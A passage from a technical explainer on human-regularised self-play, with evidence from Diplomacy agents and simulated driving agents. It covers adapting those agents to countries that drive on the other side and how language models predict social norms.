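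Lerer and Peysakhovich's method applied its cloning term only to situations in the data. Here the frozen model makes predictions in every situation the agent reaches during self-play, including those the human drivers never encountered. Those predictions may be poor, but the agent also learns from the reward.

#### One situation with two actions

In the two-driver game, an agent meets an oncoming car and earns 1 point if both keep to the same side. Suppose a rough model of local drivers gives keeping right a probability of 0.9. If the agent keeps right with probability 0.99, then

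*D* = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

The table gives the result for four policies when the other car is a copy of the agent and λ is 0.075.

| Probability of keeping right | Average reward | *D* | Reward − 0.075 × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 3.82 | 0.694 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.37 | 0.472 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.14 | 0.969 |

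Keeping left and keeping right tie at 0.980 without the penalty, but keeping right is clearly better with it. The agent also scores higher by keeping right more consistently than the cloned model predicts. A mediocre clone can therefore show the agent which side to drive on without making the agent equally mediocre.

Keeping left is still a stable outcome, because two agents that already keep left about 92% of the time have no reason to change. But agents now move toward keeping right whenever their starting probability of doing so is above about 43%, so agents that start out choosing at random end up on the right. Raising λ above about 0.144 would remove the left-keeping outcome.

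### Evidence from Diplomacy

The method comes from research on games, and much of the evidence for it comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match, so allies have to expect the same move. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

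In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy by self-play, without human data. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, where cooperation is useless. In the full seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11.0%, below an equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%.

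DORA had learned to play well with its own copies, but not with people or even with other agents trained the same way. When the researchers put one DORA among six copies of an agent from a second training run, it scored 7.5%. One agent from the second run scored 3.2% among six DORAs. Left-keeping and right-keeping cars show the same kind of clash in cross-play.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) modifies search, the process by which a game program looks ahead before it moves, by adding a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In Diplomacy, the resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

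A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play. Their version swaps τ and π in the formula for *D*. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected reward for action *a*, the agent ends up choosing *a* with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ).

Suppose people choose between two actions in the ratio 9 to 1, and the rarer action is worth λ points more. The agent then chooses between them in the ratio 9 to 2.7. It never takes an action that people never take, however many points that action would earn. The driving formula above instead penalizes the agent for never doing something that people sometimes do.

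Four agents played a total of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The ranks cover the 43 participants, human or agent, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
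| BRBot | Trained to beat a model of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament is good evidence that human data helped but doesn't show that the penalty was better than BRBot's simpler approach. A larger test among computer players gives more support for the penalty, with the two Diplodocus agents scoring 28% and 29% and BRBot scoring 18%. An agent that started from a human model but trained by self-play without a penalty scored 15%, because it drifted away from human play. The penalty therefore has to stay in place throughout training.

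### From Diplomacy to driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the method to cars. They point out that self-play agents, trained among copies of themselves, may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. Their human model learned from 200 scenes of 9 seconds each, or 30 minutes in total, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. The only reward was 1 point for reaching a goal. The researchers left out terms for safe gaps and traffic rules so that these behaviors could come from the human model.

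They tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes, both in human replay and among copies of the agent.

| Agent | Reached its goal in human replay | Hit a vehicle in human replay | Hit a vehicle among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 76.3% | 14.7% | 6.4% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed human drivers, but only to the clone's level. The agent trained with it reached its goal far more often than the clone did. In a sample of failures, the researchers attributed about 35% to not anticipating these drivers and another 35% to faulty data, such as goals that no car could reach.

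#### A larger model of human driving

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used far more human data. Its agents train by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a large model that sees the whole scene and was trained on the full Waymo training set. The researchers scored the agents with Waymo's realism score, which compares the speeds, gaps and road positions of simulated traffic with those in the recordings.

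| Method | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method | 0.716 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| CAT-K, an imitation model | 0.766 |

In this comparison, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method also had the full training set, but its clone was small and received information only about the agent's surroundings. More data alone therefore brought little improvement. Chang and colleagues credit SPACeR's lead to its stronger reference model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SPACeR still scored 0.73 with a reference model that scored only 0.64.

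The realism score also has flaws. In one scene, the SPACeR agent lost points for driving straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park, although both choices were legal. When sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide, an agent can score higher by repeating the collision.

### Thirty minutes of driving

In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the half hour of data with a faster simulator and many more practice scenes. The clone again learned from 200 nine-second clips of Waymo's expert drivers. It completed only 37% of the human-replay test scenes without an accident. The agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They practised for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

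The main test used 10,000 new scenes in human replay. The researchers counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. They compared their agents with versions of SMART, an imitation model, trained on increasing amounts of data. The table gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision.

| Human driving data | SMART | Self-play with the penalty |
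|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% (no penalty) |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

The imitation model kept improving with more data, whereas the regularised agents barely improved after the first half hour of data. With 30 minutes of data, the regularised agents caused fewer than half as many collisions as the imitation model did with 52 days. They also caused milder collisions than unregularised agents did. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) in 2.0% of their collisions, compared with 23.3% for unregularised agents.

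However, the share of scenes in which the agent left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had seen a similar effect, which they attributed to the agents copying some of the clone's bad actions. The increase cancels over half of the reduction in at-fault collisions if both kinds of accident count equally.

#### Pace, distance and yielding

The regularised agents also drove more like people. Their realism score was 0.725, compared with 0.680 without the penalty and 0.755 for the imitation model. More human data didn't raise the regularised agents' score.

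The largest difference was in pace. Unregularised agents finished a scene in 38 steps on average (3.8 seconds), while regularised agents took 64. With regularisation, the average distance from the recorded driver's position also fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres to the side.

In videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the regularised agents leave longer gaps to the car ahead, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. They didn't count how often this happened, so the evidence for more courteous driving is weaker than the evidence for slower driving.

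#### Hard scenes

In many of the recorded scenes, the car reaches its goal without having to interact with other road users. So the researchers picked the 200 test scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed others' paths most often, and ran each scene ten times.

| Agent | At-fault collisions in hard scenes |
|---|---|
| Self-play, no human model | 4.9% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of data | 2.6% |
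| Self-play with 30 hours of data | 2.1% |
| SMART with 52 days of data | 2.7% |

In these scenes, where drivers most need to coordinate, the regularised agents roughly kept their percentage-point lead over ordinary self-play but lost their lead over imitation. The difference between 2.6% and 2.7% is much smaller than the standard error of 0.4 points. The paper's statement that the agents kept the same lead is therefore roughly true only of the comparison with self-play. Even so, half an hour of data plus practice worked about as well as imitation with 52 days of data.

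### Did the data supply conventions or patience?

The half hour of human driving could have helped by showing the agents which of several equally good conventions people follow, or by making them more patient than their reward had made them. The results fit the second explanation better.

The reward favored faster driving because it discounted later rewards by 1% per step. A goal reached after 38 steps was worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points, and one reached after 64 steps only 0.53, so driving at the slower pace earned the agent about 0.16 points less per trip. Human data therefore had to move the agent toward a pace that earned less reward, whereas driving on the left or the right earned the same reward and the data only had to determine which side the agent chose.

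The penalty formula shows how far it can do this. Suppose an agent can either wait for another car or go first, and people wait 90% of the time. With λ at 0.075, the best policy depends on what waiting does to the reward:

| Effect of waiting on the reward | Probability that the agent waits |
|---|---|
| Gains 0.5 | 99% |
| None | 90% |
| Loses 0.05 | 79% |
| Loses 0.5 | 13% |

When different actions would earn the same reward, the agent does what people do. It mostly keeps a courtesy that reduces its reward slightly, but drops one that reduces it a lot. A norm that often requires a long wait would therefore need a higher λ or its own term in the reward, however much human data the designers had.

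The position errors also suggest that the unregularised agents mainly lacked patience. Their average sideways error of 2.4 metres is less than the width of a typical lane, so they mostly took the same route as people but drove too fast. They didn't need the half hour of recordings to find the right side of the road, because every car started where a real car had been and had a goal that a real driver had reached.

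The researchers also tested the agents in the hard scenes among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula. The penalty reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8% among these cars and from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed human drivers. The larger reduction among human drivers hints that the agents gained some knowledge of human habits, which would help only with people, as well as general caution, but the difference between the two reductions is too uncertain to settle the question.

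Caution can also come from other sources. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction to test self-play agents that had no human model. Cornelisse and Vinitsky worked on both this paper and the half-hour experiment. The paper scored driving from 0 to 100 based on safety, reaching the goal, comfort and lane-keeping. The self-play agents averaged 59 among other self-play agents, 45 among Intelligent Driver Model cars and 37 among replayed humans. Longer training didn't help. Even after 100 billion steps, the agents collided with Intelligent Driver Model cars about ten times as often as with self-play traffic.

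The researchers then combined the self-play agent with a cautious planner that follows hand-written rules, and the score among replayed humans rose from 37 to 52. This required no recordings of human actions. Part of the gain came from smoother driving, which the score also counts, but the result shows that an agent can perform poorly among people without having learned the wrong convention.

A more direct test would be to train agents without human data, using a reward that doesn't encourage hurry. If their collision rate with replayed human drivers fell to 0.7%, that would suggest that agents trained with the half hour of human data learned patience from it, which a designer could have written into the reward. If the rate stayed near 2%, slowing down wouldn't be enough, and the agents would also need to learn something about people.

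### What the half hour leaves out

#### Starting positions and goals

The 30-minute figure covers only the recordings that trained the clone. The self-play agents practised in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the roads and each car's starting position and goal. At 9 seconds each, 50,000 scenes amount to 125 hours of traffic.

Having more scenes to practise in did more to prevent collisions than the driving data did. Agents with 30 minutes of driving data caused a collision in 14% of the main test scenes when they had practised in only 10 scenes, but in 0.7% when they had practised in 50,000. For agents with no human model, collisions of all kinds also fell, from 25% to about 2%.

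Starting positions and goals are easier to collect than complete driving recordings, and the agents never saw how people drove between them. But these positions and goals, like the lane directions on a map, contain human choices, including where people are heading and how closely cars queue. A team with only half an hour of recordings and no other traffic data could not repeat the experiment.

#### Drivers who don't react

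In human replay, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. This can make an agent look worse than it is, because a real driver would often brake to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues note that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that the agent could hardly have avoided them.

Replay can also make an agent look better than it is, because an agent can do well by treating every other car as an obstacle on a fixed path, without knowing how to negotiate. Agents trained directly against replayed drivers caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes in replay, fewer than the regularised agents. But when they drove among copies of themselves, which reacted to them, they collided in 0.8–1.2% of cases.

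Suppose an agent and a person reach a narrow gap together. The person might slow down to see what the agent will do, take its hesitation as an offer and then go. A replayed driver goes or waits just as in the recording, so a test with replayed drivers can't show whether the agent's hesitation would confuse someone or whether both cars would end up waiting. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested testing agents with people who drive in virtual reality, which would cover such cases without endangering anyone.

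#### Norms that rarely come up

Half an hour is also too short to contain many unwritten norms. A situation that arises on average once every 30 minutes of driving has a 37% chance of being absent from a random half hour, and one that arises every ten hours has a 95% chance. Designers would need about 30 hours of recordings to have a 95% chance of capturing even one example of the rarer situation, and a clone would probably need several. Taking the half hour from 200 separate clips adds more variety than a single trip would, but doesn't make rare events much more likely to appear.

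The penalty could even do harm in such cases, because the frozen model makes a prediction in every situation, including those absent from its training data. For example, an agent that obeys a police officer directing traffic would lose reward for departing from what people do at similar junctions without one.

Some norms can't appear in this simulator. The agents observe the road layout and the positions, sizes, headings and speeds of nearby road users, but not traffic lights, indicators or headlights, so they couldn't learn what a flash of the headlights means even from 52 days of recordings.

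Choosing recordings deliberately might help more than adding random hours of driving. A designer could collect clips of merges, narrow streets and hand signals, and leave ordinary driving to self-play, but would first have to know which situations have a local norm. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, predicting how much human data a behaviour requires, and what kind, is an open problem.

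## Moving to a country that drives on the other side

When a driving agent moves to a country that drives on the other side, its developers have to replace whatever made it keep to the old side. If that was the map, a new map may be enough. Agents trained on recordings of Boston drivers have learned to keep left in simulated Singapore traffic without any recordings of local drivers. Companies that have switched sides on real roads still collected local driving data, and countries also differ in many other driving rules.

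### Where an agent gets its driving side

The table shows four possible sources and what each requires for a move from France to Japan.

| Source of the driving side | Example | What the developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus for every second on the right-hand side | Reverse the bonus and retrain |
| Map | Lane directions, as in Gigaflow and TerraZero | Load a Japanese map |
| Human data | A clone of French drivers | Record Japanese drivers and retrain |
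| Trained network | A network that has learned both sides and chooses from what it sees | Nothing, if Japanese roads offer the same cues |

Most systems combine several sources of information about which side to drive on, and moving to a country that drives on the other side shows which source the agent relies on. For example, an agent that has learned "keep right" from its data may drift into the oncoming lane even though the map shows the correct direction.

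### From Boston to Singapore

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* describes a test of this move between Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. Its method, NOMAD, uses examples of human driving from the old city and a map of the new one.

NOMAD starts the new agent from a behavioural clone trained on 3,200 nine-second scenes of Boston traffic, or 8 hours in total. It also uses a frozen copy of the clone as the model of human behaviour in human-regularised self-play, with a penalty weight λ of 0.08.

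From Singapore, NOMAD takes a map of the lanes and their directions, the speed limits and the typical density of traffic. Training then has three steps:

1. A program places cars on the lanes, facing the legal direction. Their starting speeds average 85% of the speed limit.
2. It gives each car a goal further along the connected lanes, about as far away as the car would travel in nine seconds at its starting speed.
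3. Copies of the agent drive to these goals. Each earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The program generated 25,600 such scenes, and the agents practised for a billion steps.

The reward has no term for the side of the road, but a car has to come within 2 metres of its goal, which is normally in a left-hand lane. A car that stayed on the right would usually miss the goal.

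The researchers also used a little information about local drivers. They estimated traffic density from recordings made in Singapore. Their map had no speed limits, so they used the highest starting speed of any recorded car in each map section. A developer could get the density from traffic sensors and the speed limits from road signs. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference to the results.

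#### The pull of the old city

The penalty discourages the agent from switching sides, because it pulls the agent towards the behaviour of drivers who keep right. Suppose the Boston model gives keeping right a probability of 90%, but a car has to keep left to earn its 1 point. With λ at 0.08, the best policy keeps left 93% of the time. A real trip repeats the choice at every step, so the exact figure means little, but the example shows that the reward for keeping left can outweigh the penalty.

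But the penalty preserves Boston habits that don't conflict with the map or the reward. Suppose drivers in Boston usually take a gap that drivers in Singapore leave open for others, and a car can reach its goal either way. The agent will then take the gap in Singapore too.

#### Results

The researchers tested the agents in 800 recorded Singapore scenes, with the agent controlling every moving car. The realism score is the same Waymo measure as in the SPACeR comparison.

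| Agent | Reached its goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no human model | About 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to the agent's options | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's ranges cover versions saved at different points in training. The versions that reached more goals drove slightly less like people. Agents trained by self-play without a human model reached nearly every goal but drove much less like the recorded drivers, so the Boston recordings were useful even in a city where people drive on the other side.

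The local map was also necessary. When the researchers ran the self-play in Boston instead, the agent did better in Singapore than the clone but much worse than NOMAD. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training improved only modestly on NOMAD.

All the Singapore scenes come from one district, and the training and test scenes share its streets. The test therefore shows that the agents could handle new traffic on streets they had practised on. A developer with a map of the new city could also have agents practise on its streets first.

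#### What the agents learned

Most of the improvement came from more cars staying on the road. The share that left it fell from 36.0% for the Boston clone to 0.9% for NOMAD. The share that ran out of time without an accident fell from 20.5% to 6.5%, and the share that collided fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

Driving on the wrong side could cause crashes, even though the clone's collision rate was low. Half of the test scenes contained three vehicles or fewer, so a car on the wrong side often met nobody. In one scene where two cars did meet, both drifted to their right and crashed head-on after 3.3 seconds. After NOMAD training, both kept left and reached their goals.

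The agents adapted to Singapore's roads, but there is little sign that they learned to treat other drivers as people in Singapore do. The part of the realism score for staying on the road and away from its edges rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87. The part for interactions, such as distances to other cars, hardly changed, and the part for speed and acceleration fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The researchers acknowledge that a map alone doesn't capture local driving culture, and that their score doesn't directly measure horn use or courtesy gestures.

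### Mirroring the map

A simpler way to change sides is to mirror the map and leave the agent unchanged. Traffic on a mirrored map of Singapore drives on the right, which should match the convention a Boston clone learned. The table gives the share of goals each clone reached.

| Clone | In its own city | In the other city | In the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
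| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring helped very little. In Singapore, the Boston clone was 13.2 percentage points behind the local clone, and mirroring recovered only 1.7 of those points. In Boston, the Singapore clone was 19.1 points behind the local one, and mirroring recovered 1.5. Gains this small could be due to chance, and realism scores fell slightly in both cases.

The researchers conclude that the driving side accounts for only part of the difficulty. Cities also differ in junction shape, lane width and traffic density. Lanes in Singapore are often narrower, for example, and the Boston clone drifted off the road there. The results of a move from Boston to Pittsburgh, where people also drive on the right, support this conclusion. NOMAD improved on the clone by about as much in that move as in the moves that changed sides.

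However, the experiment is a weak test of mirroring, because both clones failed in more than 40% of cases even at home and the roads were nearly empty. A competent agent in heavy traffic would probably gain more from mirroring, since driving on the wrong side would cause most of its crashes. The experiment does show that moving a poor driver to the correct side of the road doesn't make it competent in a new city.

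### Do separately trained agents agree?

The researchers also used cross-play to check whether separate training runs had settled on different conventions. They trained five agents for each move and tested all 25 pairings. For the Singapore version that reached the most goals, the success rate was 94.3% whether agents drove with copies of themselves or with agents from other runs. Across all versions tested in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, the two rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

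The researchers credit this agreement to the clone, which starts every run from a similar point and keeps it close to the same human habits. The map probably also contributed, because its lane directions and goals gave every run the same driving side. The agents also had few chances to develop rival conventions because cars were far apart during training. In a typical generated training scene, the average distance from a car to its nearest neighbour was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recorded test scenes. Cross-play in dense traffic, with and without the human model, would help to separate these explanations.

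Agents that coordinate well with each other also don't necessarily coordinate as well with people. When a NOMAD agent drove a single car among replayed human drivers, it reached its goal less often than among copies of itself, but it still did much better than the clone. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on the other car cooperating. Some of these failures might not happen with real drivers, who can react, unlike the replayed ones.

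### How companies have changed sides

#### Wayve: from Britain to the United States

Wayve, a London company, trained a neural network on British roads to drive without detailed maps, and began testing it in the United States in October 2024. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the network drove worse there at first, improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and improved 40-fold with a further 400 hours.

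According to *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a company press release published by Automotive World, the 500 hours took eight weeks to collect and brought the network close to its British performance. Neither account explains how Wayve measured performance, so the multiples are hard to interpret. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 500 hours is about 10,000 miles.

Wayve's 500 hours are a thousand times the half hour that Cornelisse and colleagues used to train their human model. The comparison is not quite fair, because simulated agents receive exact positions and don't have to recognise American signs and road markings. Wayve's network also had to learn four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short freeway ramps. The published figures don't separate the data needed to change sides from the data needed to learn these rules.

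Before any training in Germany, a network trained on British and American data performed three times as well there as the British network had in its first American tests. Wayve credits the more varied training data. But the move to Germany was also easier because the network had already learned to drive on the right in the United States.

#### One network for both sides

By 2025, Wayve was using one network to drive in both left-hand and right-hand traffic. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes supervised drives in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining for any region. The company had no data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. An announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, later put the total at more than 500 cities.

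These drives show that one network can follow either convention, but not that it can infer one that is missing from its training data. Wayve's training fleets drove in London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, and in Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it keeps right. Wayve lists Minato in Japan among the cities with no prior data, but Minato is a ward of Tokyo, so the network had already trained on plenty of left-hand traffic nearby.

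Without a detailed map, the network has to choose which side to drive on from other cues, such as road markings and the cars around it. Engineers can't easily check which cues it uses. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

#### Waymo: from the United States to Tokyo and London

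Waymo announced in *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (December 2024) that its system would learn to drive on the left in Tokyo. According to The Robot Report, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu would first drive the cars manually to map seven areas of the city. Waymo later reported that the cars were driving themselves there, with Nihon Kotsu staff behind the wheel.

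Waymo (2026) describes a process for London that resembles NOMAD but with more local driving. Local professionals drove the cars for tens of thousands of miles, and the company used what it learned to train the system in a simulated London. In April 2026, Waymo began autonomous driving in London with specialists behind the wheel. By then, its cars had driven 170 million miles in the United States without a human driver. Even 100,000 miles in London would be 0.06% of that distance, so Waymo evidently expected most of what the system had learned in the United States to transfer.

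In September 2025, Tesla released its driver-supervised system in Australia and New Zealand, which drive on the left. The release shows that Tesla considered the system ready for left-hand traffic with a person supervising, but it doesn't show how much local data Tesla needed to adapt it.

### What a mirrored American driver gets wrong in Britain

Suppose a developer has a policy π that drives well in the United States and wants to use it in Britain without retraining. Let *M* be the operation that swaps left and right. The mirrored policy is

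π′(*o*) = *M*(π(*M*(*o*))).

The developer mirrors what the agent observes, so that a British road looks American, and then mirrors the action the policy chooses. If the policy steers 5 degrees to the right, the car steers 5 degrees to the left. This works for an agent that receives positions and speeds. An agent that uses cameras would see the writing on every sign backwards, so the developer would have to handle signs separately.

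| Situation | American policy | After mirroring | Correct in Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way road | Keeps right | Keeps left | Yes |
| Roundabout | Goes anticlockwise and yields to cars from the left | Goes clockwise and yields to cars from the right | Yes |
| Motorway | Overtakes on the left | Overtakes on the right | Yes |
| Red light | May turn right after stopping | May turn left after stopping | No, unless a green arrow allows it |
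| Crossroads without signs or markings | Yields to a car on the right | Yields to a car on the left | No, neither car has priority |

The direction of travel around the roundabout is correct because it follows from the driving side. A car that enters from the left-hand side of the road can join clockwise traffic without crossing it, and the cars already on the roundabout come from its right. An anticlockwise roundabout would work worse in a country that drives on the left, so the direction is no longer arbitrary once the side is fixed.

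Whether drivers may turn on red doesn't follow from the driving side in this way. A left turn in Britain is as short as a right turn in the United States, and neither crosses oncoming traffic. But British law doesn't permit the turn on red, while parts of Australia, which also drives on the left, allow it at junctions with a sign.

Priority at crossroads shows even more clearly that two left-right rules can be independent. Japan and Australia both drive on the left, but at an ordinary crossroads without signs or signals, a Japanese driver yields to a car from the left and an Australian driver yields to a car from the right. The mirrored American policy yields to the left, which is correct in Japan and wrong in Australia. Mirroring reverses every left-right choice together, so it can't set the driving side and the priority rule separately.

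Training on randomly mirrored maps, as Gigaflow does, has the same limit. The agent learns to drive on either side, but if its American maps allowed right turns on red, the mirrored ones would allow left turns on red. Britain prohibits those turns, so the developer has to add that rule separately.

Mirroring does not change rules that don't involve left or right. Jaywalking, for example, is not an offence in Britain, although it is in the United States and many other countries (Fortune, 2026). An agent that has learned to expect pedestrians mainly at crosswalks will expect the same in London after mirroring, and may be slow to anticipate someone who steps out between parked cars. Mirroring also does not change a flash of the headlights, so the agent will interpret it as it learned to in the original country.

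Courtesy on narrow streets combines both problems. If parked cars on both sides of a London street leave only one lane, the mirrored agent will correctly look for a gap on its left. But mirroring doesn't determine which of two approaching drivers should pull in, or how long the other should wait. A traffic code gives the rule on turning at a red light, which a developer or a language model can look up, but local drivers mostly settle who pulls in by watching each other.

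## Learning norms from text and from sanctions

A driving agent can learn some norms without watching anyone drive, from what people write about norms and from their objections when others break them. Large language models predict what Americans consider appropriate better than almost any individual American does, but they underestimate how much norms differ between countries. Honks and fines are evidence of what people object to, although a honk rarely shows which norm a driver broke. Recordings of traffic remain the best source for learning timing and distances.

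### Four sources of norms

An agent can learn how to behave from a designer's reward, from text, from sanctions (other people's approval and punishment) or from observed conduct, and each source suits different norms.

| Source | Example | Conveys well | Conveys badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A penalty for driving in the oncoming lane | Rules that the designer knows and the simulator can measure | Norms that nobody has noticed, or that are hard to measure, such as yielding |
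| Text | A traffic code | Which rules exist and what a signal means | Timing, distances and small local differences |
| Sanctions | A honk or a fine | Whether people object to something | What exactly they object to, and rules that nobody breaks |
| Observed conduct | Recorded traffic | Timing, distances and which convention people follow | Whether people think they ought to behave that way |

An agent encounters human behaviour directly only through sanctions and observed conduct. When it learns from a reward or a text, it relies on a description by someone else who has watched the traffic. Lane directions on a map count as text here because a mapmaker wrote them down.

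On the street that parked cars narrow to a single lane, local drivers might expect whoever is nearer a gap to pull in. A designer who knows this can penalize an agent that breaks this rule. A guide for learner drivers might state the rule in one sentence, and a driver who has to reverse because someone broke it might honk. Recordings would show which car pulls in and how early it slows down, but, as with the Pittsburgh left, they wouldn't show whether drivers are following a norm or only avoiding a crash.

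Sanctions can give an agent evidence of what drivers expect of one another, as when someone honks at a driver who doesn't pull in. These expectations matter because a social norm, by Bicchieri's definition, depends on what people think others expect of them. But sanctions are rare when nearly everyone complies. Hardly anyone drives on the wrong side of the road, so an agent that learned only from honks and fines could go years without seeing a sanction for breaking the most important convention in traffic.

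### How well language models predict norms

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it about how people behave and what others think of that behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how much models learn about norms in the United States. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), then asked language models to estimate the average ratings.

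GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people gave their own opinions. Someone who disliked chewing gum in class would have counted as inaccurate, even if they knew that most Americans don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard, but they acknowledge that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too. The results are still good evidence that text contains a lot of information about unwritten American norms.

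The models also made similar mistakes. People rated mumbling at the movies 4, while all four models predicted a rating below 2. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. A model could misjudge driving in the same way, since "edging forward" at a junction sounds pushy even where it helps other drivers.

#### Differences between countries

For a car that moves abroad, the differences between countries matter more than the American average. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covering 150 scenarios. The models estimated the average rating in each society.

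The researchers measured separately how well a model matched the pattern of ratings across countries and how well it matched their spread. Suppose the average ratings of a behaviour in three countries are −1, 0 and 1. If a model's ratings are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, they have the right pattern but only half the spread. Ratings of 1, 0 and −1 would match the spread but reverse the pattern.

| Model | Spread, as a share of the real spread | Correlation with the real pattern |
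|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models therefore understated the differences between societies, and they often failed to identify which societies were stricter. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Asking in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match.

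Most of the survey participants were students, but the averages for students and for everyone were almost identical, so this probably doesn't explain the errors. The researchers didn't ask the models for extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

Neither study included driving, but Eriksson and colleagues found that the models were much better at predicting where people accept kissing and flirting than where they accept talking or reading a newspaper. One possible reason is that people write more about behaviour they find vulgar. Few people write about ordinary matters such as who pulls in on a narrow street, so language models may have learned little about how this varies from place to place.

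### Text as exposure at one remove

An agent that learns from text still depends on human behaviour, because the writers had to observe it or take part in it. The agent receives only what the writers noticed and thought worth mentioning.

Timing and distance are the hardest parts of a driving norm to put into words. A guide might tell drivers to leave enough room for a merging car. At 30 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 12.5 metres and a gap of 2.5 seconds is about 21 metres. Drivers in one city may treat the shorter gap as an invitation to merge while drivers in another may not, yet both would say they leave enough room. The car that confused a family at the kerb in Brown's videos had the wrong timing, although it made no move that a written rule would forbid.

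Text can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on a body of texts may keep obsolete norms alive, such as the outdated parenting norms in old children's stories. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, most existing Swedish books about driving became wrong about which side to use.

Text is better than recordings for teaching agents about rare events. Two sentences can explain what a rolling roadblock is and what drivers should do. Text can also explain what an arbitrary signal means, as the written conventions did for the language models that played Hanabi. One sentence about flashing headlights in Italy could replace many recordings in which the driver's intention is unclear.

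### Adapting a plan to the local traffic code

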